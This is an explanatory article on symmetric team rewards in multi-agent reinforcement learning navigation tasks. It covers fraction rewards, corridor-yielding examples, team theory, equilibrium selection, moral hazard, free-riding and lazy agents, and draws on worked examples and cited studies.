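# Symmetric team rewards and the incentive to cooperate in multi-agent navigation tasks

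## What is a symmetric team reward, and in which tasks is it used?

A symmetric team reward is a training signal that gives every learning agent in a group the same number, regardless of what each one did. Researchers use it in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In navigation tasks, where agents have to reach a destination, the simplest symmetric team reward is the fraction of agents that arrived. Typical applications are delivery fleets, warehouse robots, trains on a shared network and teams of search robots.

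### One small gridworld

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents on a 6-by-6 grid with two goal cells. An agent is a program that picks one action at each time step, here to stay put or to move up, down, left or right. Its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, is in this case a neural network that takes in the agent's last four observations and outputs a probability for each action. An episode, or one run of the task, begins with the agents and goals on random cells and ends when the agents stand on different goals or after 200 steps, whichever comes first.

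The reward is a number that the environment returns after each step. Neither agent is assigned a goal. Both agents get +1 when they occupy different goals, lose 0.10 when they stand on the same goal, and lose 0.01 for every step. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make actions that tend to lead to high reward more likely.

Under partial observability, each agent sees only part of the situation, so others may know things it needs. Hill and colleagues ran the grid task with full and partial observability, using agents that could send each other one bit per step. The pair succeeded in 89.4% of episodes when each agent knew where everything was, and in 31.89% when each could see only objects within a range of 3.

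### The fraction reward

Now take N agents, each with a goal to reach. Let s_i be 1 if agent i has reached its goal by the end of the episode and 0 if it has not. The fraction reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Every agent receives R in full; they do not split it. Suppose there are four agents and A, B and C arrive while D does not. Then R = 3/4, and the pay compares with the common alternatives like this:

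| Reward | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction reward | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Individual reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed reward, w = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The individual reward depends only on whether the agent itself arrived. The all-or-nothing reward gives every agent 1 if all four arrive and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward is w·s_i + (1 − w)·R, where w sets how much the agent's own arrival counts.

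Under the fraction reward, D earns 0.75 for an episode in which it failed. A would earn another 0.25 if D got home, so A has an incentive to help D. The reward also makes learning harder, because D can infer very little about its own actions from a score of 0.75.

If the payoff has no other terms, the fraction reward creates a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same payoff from every outcome. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) write this condition as R_1 = R_2 = ... = R_N and treat it as the defining feature of the fully cooperative setting.

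"Symmetric" describes the payment. It implies nothing about what the agents can do or what they know. Liu, Li and Amato (2026), in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired an agent that only hears with an agent that only sees, put them in scanned buildings to look for objects, and paid both the same team reward. In a five-bedroom house the mixed pair found all its targets in 64.62% of episodes, against 38.97% for two seeing agents and 42.15% for two hearing ones. The hearing agent tended to locate a picture that emitted camera-shutter sounds, while the seeing agent picked out a large table. (The advantage depends on the building. In a small apartment two seeing agents did better than the mixed pair.)

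### Sum or fraction

Some experiments use the number of arrivals, S = s_1 + ... + s_N, as the reward instead of the fraction, R. Since S = N·R, for a fixed N the two rank all outcomes and all gambles over outcomes identically, so the same policies are optimal. Agents Lab's *EPyMARL 2.0*, an update to a library of training code, by default adds the agents' individual rewards into one common reward, and a setting switches the sum to a mean. If the individual rewards are arrival indicators, the mean is R.

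The equivalence holds only when N is fixed. *s³* (2026), which studies teams of language-model agents rather than navigation, avoids a summed reward because a larger team would receive more simply for being larger.

It also fails once there are private costs, meaning penalties that one agent alone bears. Say A can back out of a corridor to let D through, which raises arrivals from three to four and costs A a time penalty of 0.3. Under the fraction reward A's payoff falls from 0.75 to 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, so A does better by staying where it is. Under the sum it rises from 3 to 4 − 0.3 = 3.7, so A does better by moving. An extra arrival is worth 1/N to each agent in one case and 1 in the other, while the penalty stays the same size. Anyone who switches from sum to fraction therefore has to divide the private costs by N as well, or the agents face a different problem. (Pooling the penalties along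 with the arrivals, as EPyMARL's common reward does, avoids this, but then the costs are no longer private.)

### Three kinds of task

The formula leaves open what counts as an agent's goal, and experiments differ a good deal here.

In the most literal version of the task, each agent has its own goal. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) uses a grid where every agent has a distinct start cell and goal cell. If two agents try to enter the same free cell, one of them, chosen at random, gets in and the other stays where it was. Agents disappear from the grid when they reach their goals, so they can block each other only on the way. In versions where agents stay at their goals, one that arrives early can block a corridor for everyone behind it. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lets several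 agents occupy one cell, so no agent can block another. Each agent earns an individual reward for reaching its assigned goal. Agents cooperate only by sharing learned knowledge, and only with others that have the same goal.

Agents with separate goals may also depend on each other for information. The clearest case is Farama's *Simple Reference*, a standard test environment with two agents and three coloured landmarks, in which each agent knows its partner's target but not its own. The reward is mixed and based on distance rather than arrival. By default, half of it depends on the agent's own distance to its target and half on the average distance of both agents to their targets.

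A second family of tasks gives the team a set of interchangeable goals to divide among its members, as in the grid of Hill and colleagues. The typical failure is that two agents choose the same goal, so the reward has to count distinct goals covered. An older example is the cooperative navigation task in *SpeedyIBL* (2021), which rewards three agents collectively for the number of landmarks they cover; if all three stand on one landmark, they get one point. Dividing the number of covered landmarks by N gives the fraction reward when there are as many landmarks as agents. These numbers can differ in *HM3D-M3* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where teams of two to four simulated robots search a building for three to five objects. A found object counts for the team regardless of which robot found it, so the natural fraction is over goals rather than agents. Sharing information also matters in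 this task, since one robot may pass the plant that another is looking for.

Finally, all agents may seek a single target. They can obstruct each other at a doorway, or around the target itself if space is tight, and the first agent to see the target has information that all the others need. But it is often unclear whether every agent should arrive. Ding and colleagues note that earlier multi-robot benchmarks grant success as soon as any robot reaches the goal. Under that rule a second arrival adds nothing, whereas under the fraction reward it adds as much as the first.

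### Rewards in recent experiments

Few published experiments use this fraction alone as the reward. The closest is in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025), where a Blue team tries to reach a target on a grid while a Red team blocks the way. At each step, every Blue agent receives 100 times the change in the fraction of the team that is at the target and still active. If nobody starts at the target, those changes add up over the episode to 100 times the final fraction. So the reward differs from R in scale and in timing. The team receives it as agents arrive, and training discounts later rewards, which favours early arrival.

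The opponents are a bigger difference, because Red agents can disable Blue agents in any cell where Red outnumbers Blue. On one map, the two halves of the Blue team would both be lost if they advanced separately, but every agent gets through if they merge first.

Liu and colleagues use two reward formulas, and both depart further from the fraction. When there is one object to find, each of the two agents generates

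- a time penalty of 0.02 per step,
- a reward equal to the distance by which it has come closer to the target, and
- 20 if it stops within the success distance.

The team reward is the sum of both agents' rewards, and each agent receives the full sum. The arrival part is therefore 20 per correct stop, or 40R for a team of two. The distance term is reward shaping, which is extra reward for intermediate progress.

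When there are several objects, the team reward at each step is

$$r^{\text{team}} = -0.02 + \sum_i r_i^{\text{dist}} - 0.2\, n_{\text{stop}} + r^{\text{goal}},$$

where n_stop is the number of agents that call a stop and the goal term is 20 × (objects found so far) / (all objects), paid at each new discovery. This looks like a fraction reward over goals, but the payments accumulate. With two objects the first discovery pays 10 and the second 20, so a team that finds one of the two has collected a third of the available goal reward, not half. The formula leans towards completing the set.

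Other designs combine an individual reward with a shared one that is given only when every agent succeeds. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives a robot 0.5 the first time it reaches its own goal, gives every robot 1 when all of them are at their goals at the same time, and subtracts a penalty for collisions. If three of four robots arrive and none collide, those three receive 0.5 each and the fourth receives nothing, so the total reward is not symmetric, although the shared component is. The train-scheduling environment in *Flatland-RL* (2020) similarly combines an individual penalty for each step a train spends short of its destination with a shared reward of 1 once every train has arrived.

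### Training reward and reported score

Papers often report a different measure from the reward used to train the agents. A common one is the share of episodes in which all agents arrive, which can be far from the average fraction of agents that arrive. For example, if exactly three of four agents arrive in every episode, the average fraction is 0.75, but the share of episodes in which all arrive is zero. If all four arrive in three quarters of episodes and none arrive in the rest, both measures are 0.75.

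The average fraction f puts bounds on the share of complete episodes. The share cannot exceed f, and because the fraction in an incomplete episode is at most 1 − 1/N, the share is at least 1 − N(1 − f). For four agents and f = 0.9, it must lie between 0.6 and 0.9. For twenty agents and the same f, it could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

Papers use "success rate" to mean different things. The pathfinding work on Monte-Carlo tree search distinguishes "cooperative success rate" (whether all agents arrived) from "individual success rate" (the fraction that did). The survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) defines "success rate" as the fraction of agents at their goals, while *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) uses it for the percentage of episodes in which all agents reach their goals. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods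 for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), it means the fraction of agents that reach their assigned goals in two tasks, and whether the team discovers a landmark in time in a third.

Reporting results as a fraction also doesn't show that the agents were trained on a fraction. Ding and colleagues report the fraction of goals found because current methods rarely find all of them, so an episode-level score would be near zero. Neither of their two baselines was trained on that fraction. One was trained to imitate an oracle that assigns goals to robots, and the other uses a vision-language model without further training. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report a "reach rate" for fleets that share out targets, but their objective is a cost averaged over the agents plus a final term for how badly the fleet's end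 positions match the targets. Unlike a count of arrivals, that final term can differ between a vehicle that ends one street short of its target and one that ends across town.

The gap can also change how large an improvement appears. In the largest building that Liu and colleagues tested, with three objects to find, agents with both hearing and sight earned a much higher total reward than the other teams. They completed 26.16% of episodes, against 19.63% for the next best team, a smaller advantage than appears in the reward curves. The agents sometimes stopped after reaching the easier targets, which avoided large penalties from the distance term but left the remaining objects unfound.

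## When does the reward make helping another agent worthwhile?

Under the fraction reward, an agent's own arrival adds 1/N to its payoff, and so does anyone else's. If p_j is the probability that agent j arrives, every agent has the same expected payoff:

$$E[R] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j.$$

Suppose helping others lowers an agent's own chance of arriving by c and raises the others' chances by a total of g. Its expected payoff changes by (g − c)/N, so it should help whenever g is larger than c. For example, lowering its own chance by 0.25 to raise three others' chances by 0.1 each is worthwhile, because 0.3 exceeds 0.25. If it gives up its own certain arrival so that one agent that would otherwise fail is certain to arrive, its expected payoff stays the same.

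Unless helping carries a private cost, team size changes how much the agent gains from it, but not whether it gains.

### A blocked corridor

Take four agents. A's goal lies in a narrow corridor that B, C and D have to pass through to reach theirs. A can go straight to its goal and block the other three until time runs out, or it can back out, let them through and miss its own goal. In a milder version of the task, A still reaches its goal half the time after backing out. A's expected payoffs are:

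| Reward | A blocks | A yields and misses its goal | A yields and arrives half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual reward | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fraction reward | 1/4 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Mixed reward | w + (1 − w)/4 | 3(1 − w)/4 | w/2 + 7(1 − w)/8 |

A blocks in both versions under the individual reward and yields in both under the fraction reward. Under the all-or-nothing reward, A is indifferent in the harsher version because the four agents can never all arrive, even though yielding gets two more of them home. In the milder version all four can sometimes arrive, so A yields.

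For the mixed reward the answer depends on w, the weight on A's own arrival. In the harsher version A yields if

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(1-w) > w + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-w) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; 1-w > 2w \;\Longleftrightarrow\; w < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

In the milder version yielding costs A only half an arrival, and the condition becomes

$$\tfrac{5}{8}(1-w) > \tfrac{1}{2}w \;\Longleftrightarrow\; w < \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

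More generally, an agent with a mixed reward should help if w is below (g − c)/(g − c + Nc), so team size matters, unlike under the pure fraction reward. If A blocks three agents in a team of 20 and the other 16 are unaffected, A yields at the cost of its own goal only when w is below 1/11. The shared part of the reward shrinks with N while the individual part stays the same, so a weight that makes agents yield in a team of four may make them block in a larger one.

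The individual rewards in this example add up to the number of arrivals, which the team is trying to maximise, yet A still blocks. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes the same problem for vehicles that belong to one carrier. Each vehicle's cost covers its own travel and the congestion it suffers. If the vehicles weight travel and congestion as the carrier does, their costs sum to the carrier's total. But a vehicle that minimises only its own cost ignores the delay it causes to the others.

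### Team theory

Economists studied common payoffs long before anyone trained agents with them. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed the team as a particularly simple form of organisation to study first. Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) defined a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. The members still control different decisions and may act on different information (Radner, 2018).

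Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, asked how the head of an organisation could get employees to behave like such a team, and compared two familiar pay schemes. One pays a worker a wage only for making the correct decision. In the corridor, this would mean paying A for backing out. This works, but the payer has to know what every agent did and what it should have done.

The other scheme is profit sharing, where each employee gets a fixed salary plus some positive share of the organisation's payoff. The best joint strategy is then an equilibrium, and the head needs to know only the final result. The fraction reward is a profit-sharing scheme with no salary, where the payoff is the number of arrivals and each agent's share is 1/N. Groves noted that profit sharing doesn't distinguish good performance from bad, so one member's mistake lowers everyone's reward. The fraction reward has the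 same drawback.

Groves's result holds for any positive share. He remarked in a footnote that a larger share might well motivate people more, but that economic theory normally assumes a profit-maximiser will pursue even the smallest gain. The 1/N analysis makes the same assumption.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which reward functions lead reinforcement learning agents to produce a high score for the whole system when each agent pursues its own reward. They pointed out that a designer of artificial agents has more freedom than a regulator of human markets, since the agents have no prior preferences to work around. The fraction reward uses that freedom most directly by giving every agent the system's score. Wolpert and Tumer also wanted each agent to have a realistic chance of optimising its reward, which sharing the score doesn't guarantee.

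Much of team theory concerns information, and a small change to the corridor example shows why. Suppose A can't see behind itself. With probability r, B, C and D need the corridor; otherwise they get home by another route whatever A does. A always misses its goal if it backs out. Backing out therefore adds 3r expected arrivals and removes one, so A should yield if r is above 1/3. At exactly r = 1/3, A expects three arrivals either way. If A knew whether the others needed the corridor, it would yield only when they did, and expected arrivals would rise to 3⅔. Each agent's expected reward would rise by 1/6, including the rewards of the agents that could give A this information.

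### The best joint policy is an equilibrium, and so are some worse ones

In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If an agent could raise its payoff that way, it would raise everyone's payoff equally, so the joint policy would not have been the best. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) credit Marschak and Radner with this "obvious point" in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*.

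Team theorists call a plan person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it alone. Such a plan need not be the best one for the team, as Bauso and Pesenti (2012) note in *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions*.

Here is a navigation task where it isn't. Two slow agents, X and Y, start in front of two fast agents, P and Q. A narrow hall leads to all four goals, but nobody can overtake in it, and P and Q run out of time if even one slow agent is ahead of them. X and Y can also leave through a side gate, which is so heavy that it opens only if both push. P and Q always take the hall. The fraction reward then depends on what X and Y do:

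| | Y takes the hall | Y goes to the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X takes the hall | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| X goes to the gate | 1/4 | 1 |

If X and Y both take the hall, only they arrive. If one of them switches to the gate, that agent waits there until time runs out while the other still holds up P and Q, so the reward falls to 1/4. All four agents would prefer that X and Y both switch, because then everyone arrives, but neither X nor Y gains by switching alone.

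Some gridworlds have the same kind of requirement. In Boulder Push, a test task in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two agents on an 8-by-8 grid must work together to push a boulder to the edge.

According to Bauso and Pesenti, two members can get caught like this only if, for each of them, whether a switch helps or hurts depends on the other's choice. In the example, X's switch to the gate lowers the reward by 1/4 if Y is in the hall and raises it by 3/4 if Y is at the gate, and the same goes for Y. The number of checks needed to rule out every such case grows exponentially with the size of the team. Bauso and Pesenti also consider members who decide in groups. A pair deciding together would find the gate plan at once, but if the gate took four agents to open, pairs would get stuck too.

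### How risky is it to switch first?

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that an equilibrium of a common-payoff game can fall short of the optimum by an arbitrarily large amount. The agents in the proof have no conflict of interest, and the bad equilibrium persists because it is risky for one agent to depart from a convention alone. Under the fraction reward, the shortfall can't exceed 1, but it can come close. For example, with two slow agents and 98 fast ones, the hall plan gets 2% of the team home and the gate plan gets everyone home.

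The risk can be small or large. Let q be the probability, in X's estimation, that every other agent needed at the gate will go there. If they all go and X joins them, N agents arrive instead of one. If they don't all go, X merely loses its own arrival. Switching therefore pays when

$$q(N-1) > 1-q \;\Longleftrightarrow\; q > \tfrac{1}{N}.$$

With two slow agents and two fast ones, X must see more than a 25% chance that Y will go, but with 98 fast ones, a little over 1% is enough. So the hall plan can be a terrible equilibrium and still be easy to leave, as long as X and Y each have a little doubt that the other will stick to it.

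Switching is harder to justify when the gate needs more agents. If four slow agents have to push and there are two fast ones, X should switch only if the chance that the other three slow agents all go is above 1/6. If they decide independently, each must be at least 55% likely to go. If ten slow agents have to push instead of four, that figure rises to 76%.

In game theory, a payoff-dominant equilibrium is better for everyone, while a risk-dominant one is safer for a player who is unsure what the others will do. In the four-agent gate example with two pushers, the gate plan is both. With four pushers, the gate plan is still payoff-dominant, but staying in the hall is risk-dominant, because an agent does better there if it gives each of the others a 50% chance of going to the gate.

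### The climbing game

Researchers often study this problem in a small game that Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents choose at the same time, one a row and the other a column, and both receive the number where their choices meet. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives the payoffs as follows:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
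| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Centre | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Bottom | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best outcome is 11. But suppose each agent starts by assuming that the other chooses at random. The top row then averages 3.7, against −7.7 for the centre row and −6.3 for the bottom row. The right column averages 1.7, and the other two columns average about −6. So one agent chooses the top row, the other chooses the right column, and they get 5.

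From there they can improve one at a time. The column agent moves to the middle, which gives 6, and the row agent then moves to the centre, which gives 7. Neither can then gain by moving alone. Both would have to move at once to get 11, and if only one makes that move, the payoff is −30.

This game can be converted to a fraction reward even though some of its payoffs are negative. Adding 30 to every entry and dividing the result by 41 leaves the agents' preferences unchanged and gives a possible fraction reward for a team of 41 in which two agents make the critical choices. All 41 agents arrive in the best case and 37 arrive at the inferior equilibrium, but none arrive if only one of the two agents switches to the better plan. A fleet with a 90% arrival rate could be at such an inferior equilibrium, where experimenting would risk a large drop in arrivals.

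Some standard algorithmic remedies don't help with this. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran the climbing game 50 times with each of two methods. In one, the agents' evaluators (programs that estimate how good a choice is) used only local information, and in the other they used information from the whole team. Both methods settled on an inferior joint action. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test because many algorithms fail to reach the reward of 11 or get stuck at a safer choice.

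### Several equally good plans

Agents can also fail to coordinate when no equilibrium is bad. Two robots that meet head-on can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Both plans are optimal, but the robots collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) treats this as a problem that remains even when agents share a utility function, and discusses solving it with conventions that a designer imposes, such as a rule to keep right, or conventions that agents learn.

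The problem is worse when all agents run the same policy, which is common practice because it makes training easier. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis serve both groups and 1 if they pick the same group. Dividing this payoff by two gives a fraction reward over goals. If the taxis can't tell themselves apart, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because any choice earns 1.5 on average when the other taxi tosses a coin.

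Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the agents are interchangeable and no small change to their shared policy improves the payoff, the policy is a Nash equilibrium. The team's payoff can therefore rise only if at least two agents change. This is easy for the taxis, because once one becomes more likely to choose the home group, the other does strictly better by driving to work.

Identical agents should sometimes choose the second-best plan. In another example from the same paper, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. Robots that randomise independently with the same probabilities will achieve the one-and-nine split at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

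### Does a shared reward make agents cooperative?

Researchers usually call tasks with a shared reward "cooperative". The shared reward removes conflicts of interest within the team, and in the corridor that is enough to make A yield. But it doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists this as a separate problem called equilibrium selection. The gate and the climbing game both have suboptimal equilibria even though all rewards are shared, whereas Du and colleagues associate such equilibria with games with individual rewards.

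A shared team reward gives agents no reason to help anyone outside the team, and the corridor example shows how badly this can turn out. Emmons and colleagues extend their analysis to several teams, such as competing taxi companies, where teammates share a payoff but the teams' interests may conflict.

Suppose two fleets of four use a building with two corridors. In the first, A can block three agents of the other fleet. In the second, an agent of that fleet, E, can block A's three teammates. As before, an agent that yields misses its own goal. Each fleet uses the fraction reward for its own members:

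| | E blocks | E yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blocks | 1/4 for each fleet | 1 for A's fleet, 0 for E's |
| A yields | 0 for A's fleet, 1 for E's | 3/4 for each fleet |

A's fleet earns 1/4 more if A blocks, whatever E does, and the same is true for E and its fleet. Both agents therefore block, and each fleet gets 1/4, when each would get 3/4 if both yielded. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the two fleets, even though the rewards within each fleet are symmetric. If all eight agents instead received the fraction of the eight that arrived, A and E would both yield, because each agent's yielding would let three more agents arrive and stop only one from arriving.

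## Can an agent free-ride on the team's reward?

Under the fraction reward, an agent that does nothing is still rewarded when its teammates arrive. This alone doesn't give it a reason to stay idle, because each arrival it fails to add lowers its own reward too. If an agent stays idle when it could have contributed, it is either free-riding, meaning that it is avoiding a penalty only it would bear, or a lazy agent, meaning that it never learned that acting would increase its reward.

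The literature often uses one name for both free-riding and laziness. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao, 2023) defines laziness as badly behaving agents earning positive reward through the good behaviour of others. That covers any agent that fails while a teammate arrives, whatever the reason. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) says that lazy agents let their teammates do all the work, which describes the behaviour but not its cause. Fixing the problem requires knowing the cause, because removing a private cost gets a free-rider moving but may do nothing for a lazy agent.

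### When effort has a private cost

Suppose an agent can make an effort, such as taking a long detour, that raises its chance of arriving by d and costs it c in energy. The extra chance of an arrival is worth d/N to each agent, but only one agent pays c. Effort therefore pays for that agent only if

$$\frac{d}{N} > c.$$

The team's total payoff rises by d − c regardless of its size. With d = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the numbers are:

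| Team size | Agent's gain in reward | Agent's gain after cost | Whole team's gain after cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.114 | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.089 | −0.011 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.040 | −0.060 | 0.7 |

Making an effort raises an agent's net reward in teams of up to seven, leaves it unchanged in a team of eight, and lowers it in larger teams. The same is true when the effort helps a teammate arrive.

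Even a small gain from free-riding can lead to a large loss for the whole team. Suppose each of nine agents arrives 90% of the time with effort and 10% without, and earns the team's average arrival rate, minus 0.1 if it makes the effort. If all nine make the effort, each earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that stops while the others continue earns about 0.011 more. But every agent has this incentive, and if all nine stop, each earns 0.1.

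Basing the team reward on the number of arrivals instead of the fraction removes this dilution, as with the time penalty in the corridor, and the condition becomes d > c. Sharing the cost equally among all agents has the same effect.

A mixed reward only partly fixes the problem. In a team of 20, putting a weight w of just over 0.08 on the agent's own arrival makes the effort worthwhile. However, effort to help a teammate then earns (1 − w)d/N, which is less than the d/N it earns under the pure fraction reward.

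### Moral hazard in teams

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives the example of a software architect in a team of six who considers spending five more hours on documentation. She would bear the whole cost and get a sixth of the benefit. The paper concludes that in any team of two or more, the marginal cost of effort exceeds the member's own benefit. This is too strong as a general rule, since effort pays in teams of up to seven in the table above. It holds if members can adjust their effort gradually and are already working as hard as is best for the team, because the marginal cost of effort then equals its benefit to the whole team.

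For example, suppose an agent chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which gives it probability a of arriving and lowers its own utility by a²/2. The team does best if every agent chooses a = 1. Under the fraction reward, each agent maximises a/N − a²/2 and chooses a = 1/N. Each agent would then arrive half the time in a team of two and a tenth of the time in a team of ten.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem isn't specific to equal shares. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the argument, spells out the assumptions:

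- Each agent chooses an effort level and cares only about its pay minus its cost of effort.
- More effort by any agent always raises output, without increasing returns.
- Nobody can observe effort, so pay depends only on total output.
- The payments add up exactly to the output (budget balance).

Under these conditions, if the team's best plan requires effort from everyone, no rule for dividing the output makes that plan a Nash equilibrium.

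The proof considers an agent that slacks just enough to lower output by a small amount ε. At the efficient level of effort, the effort it saves is also worth about ε, so its pay must fall by at least that much to deter it. Because nobody knows who slacked, the same drop in output must cut every agent's pay by about ε, or nε in total for n agents. Under budget balance, total pay can fall by only ε, which is not enough with two or more agents.

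Holmstrom's solution is to give up budget balance. In Border's version, each agent receives a bonus larger than its cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nobody receives anything otherwise. An agent that slacks therefore loses its own bonus along with everyone else's. Someone outside the team must keep the withheld money, and Holmstrom suggested that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the team an advantage over partnerships.

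How much of this carries over to trained agents? Budget balance matters most, and a designer can simply drop it. The fraction reward happens to satisfy it if output means the number of arrivals, S, since each of the N agents gets S/N and the payments add up to S. Paying every agent the full S hands out N times the output. No partnership could afford that, but it costs nothing when the reward is a number in a program. (Groves's result that any positive share is enough survives only while agents have no private cost to weigh against their share.)

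Some of the other assumptions fit better than others. A simulator can log every action, so effort is hidden only in that the fraction reward ignores it, although it is still hard to work out what each action contributed. More effort doesn't always raise output either, since one agent pushing the heavy gate alone achieves nothing. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy fails in general for risk-averse members, but this is less of a worry here because standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward.

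### Do agents act on the incentive?

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested the condition on language models that read their payoffs in a prompt rather than learning them by trial and error. The task isn't navigation, but it has the right structure, because an agent can either answer its own question or give up some of its payoff to discover a hidden hazard in another agent's case.

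In the experiment that isolates the incentive, a model plays with a scripted partner for the payoff

$$U = 0.35L + 0.15F + \alpha T - kQ.$$

L is 1 if the model correctly answers its own question, F is 1 if its own final choice is right, T is 1 if both agents' final choices are right, and Q is 1 if the model queries, which incurs a penalty k. The shared part is all-or-nothing, unlike the fraction reward, and α is the model's private share of it. The script makes F equal 1 whether or not the model queries, but the team succeeds only if it does. Querying is therefore better for the model when α > 0.35 + k. With equal shares (α = 0.5), free-riding is better for the model when k exceeds 0.15, even though the team would still gain from the query.

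Malenfant varied both α and k over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013 in α. It never queried just below the boundary and always queried just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the boundary, with errors of 0.024 and 0.030.

But Opus 4.8 queried in 46.3% of all decisions where this lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both models ranked the payoffs correctly, and they sometimes said they were putting the other agent's safety first. Fable 5 was less generous in the full game, where it had to handle every stage itself. Its query rate there fell from 55.6% when queries were free to 5.6% at a cost of 0.15. So a private cost gives an agent a reason to free-ride, but it doesn't determine whether a particular model will.

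### Lazy agents

An agent can also end up idle when every reward and penalty is shared. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where one agent has learned a useful policy while a second is still trying out actions to see what they do. These actions get in the first agent's way and lower the shared reward, so the second agent learns to avoid them. For example, if a two-player soccer team is rewarded for the number of goals, the weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

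The same thing can happen in a corridor. Suppose P has learned its route and reaches its goal 90% of the time when Q doesn't obstruct it. Q still moves almost at random. If Q tries to reach its own goal, it succeeds 5% of the time and obstructs P so often that P's success rate drops to 50%.

| What Q does | P arrives | Q arrives | Fraction reward | Q's individual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
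| Stands still | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tries, unskilled | 50% | 5% | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| Tries, skilled | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the fraction reward, Q does better by standing still than by practising, so it may never become skilled. Under the individual reward, it would keep practising. Standing still isn't a Nash equilibrium, because Q alone could double the shared reward by switching straight to the skilled policy. But Q learns through small changes, and the first ones lower that reward.

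Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents on three types of gridworld task, with ten runs for each network design. In Switch, the task closest to the fraction reward, two agents start at opposite ends of a map and must pass through narrow corridors to reach goals on the other side. The team receives a reward whenever either agent reaches its goal, for a total of 2R per completed round, and rounds repeat throughout the episode.

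The clearest case of laziness came from another task, Fetch, where the team scores 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back. On the single-corridor map, agents with separate networks had the lazy agent problem even with value decomposition, the paper's own method for splitting the team's estimated value into a part for each agent. Agents that shared network weights and also received a role label learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights plausibly helps because each agent can do whatever the other learns, so neither falls far behind.

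Sunehag and colleagues also report that a central controller choosing both agents' actions could leave one active and the other idle. Free-riding can't explain that result, because a single learner has no teammate to exploit. There is less evidence for the exact mechanism, because the paper compares average team scores and doesn't measure how often a weaker agent's exploration disrupted a stronger one.

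### Detecting laziness from cause and effect

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, tried to identify lazy agents by testing whether an agent's observations help predict the team's reward. The test uses Granger causality, a statistical notion in which one series of measurements causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other. Each agent learns from the team reward multiplied by 1 if its observations pass the test and by 0 if they don't.

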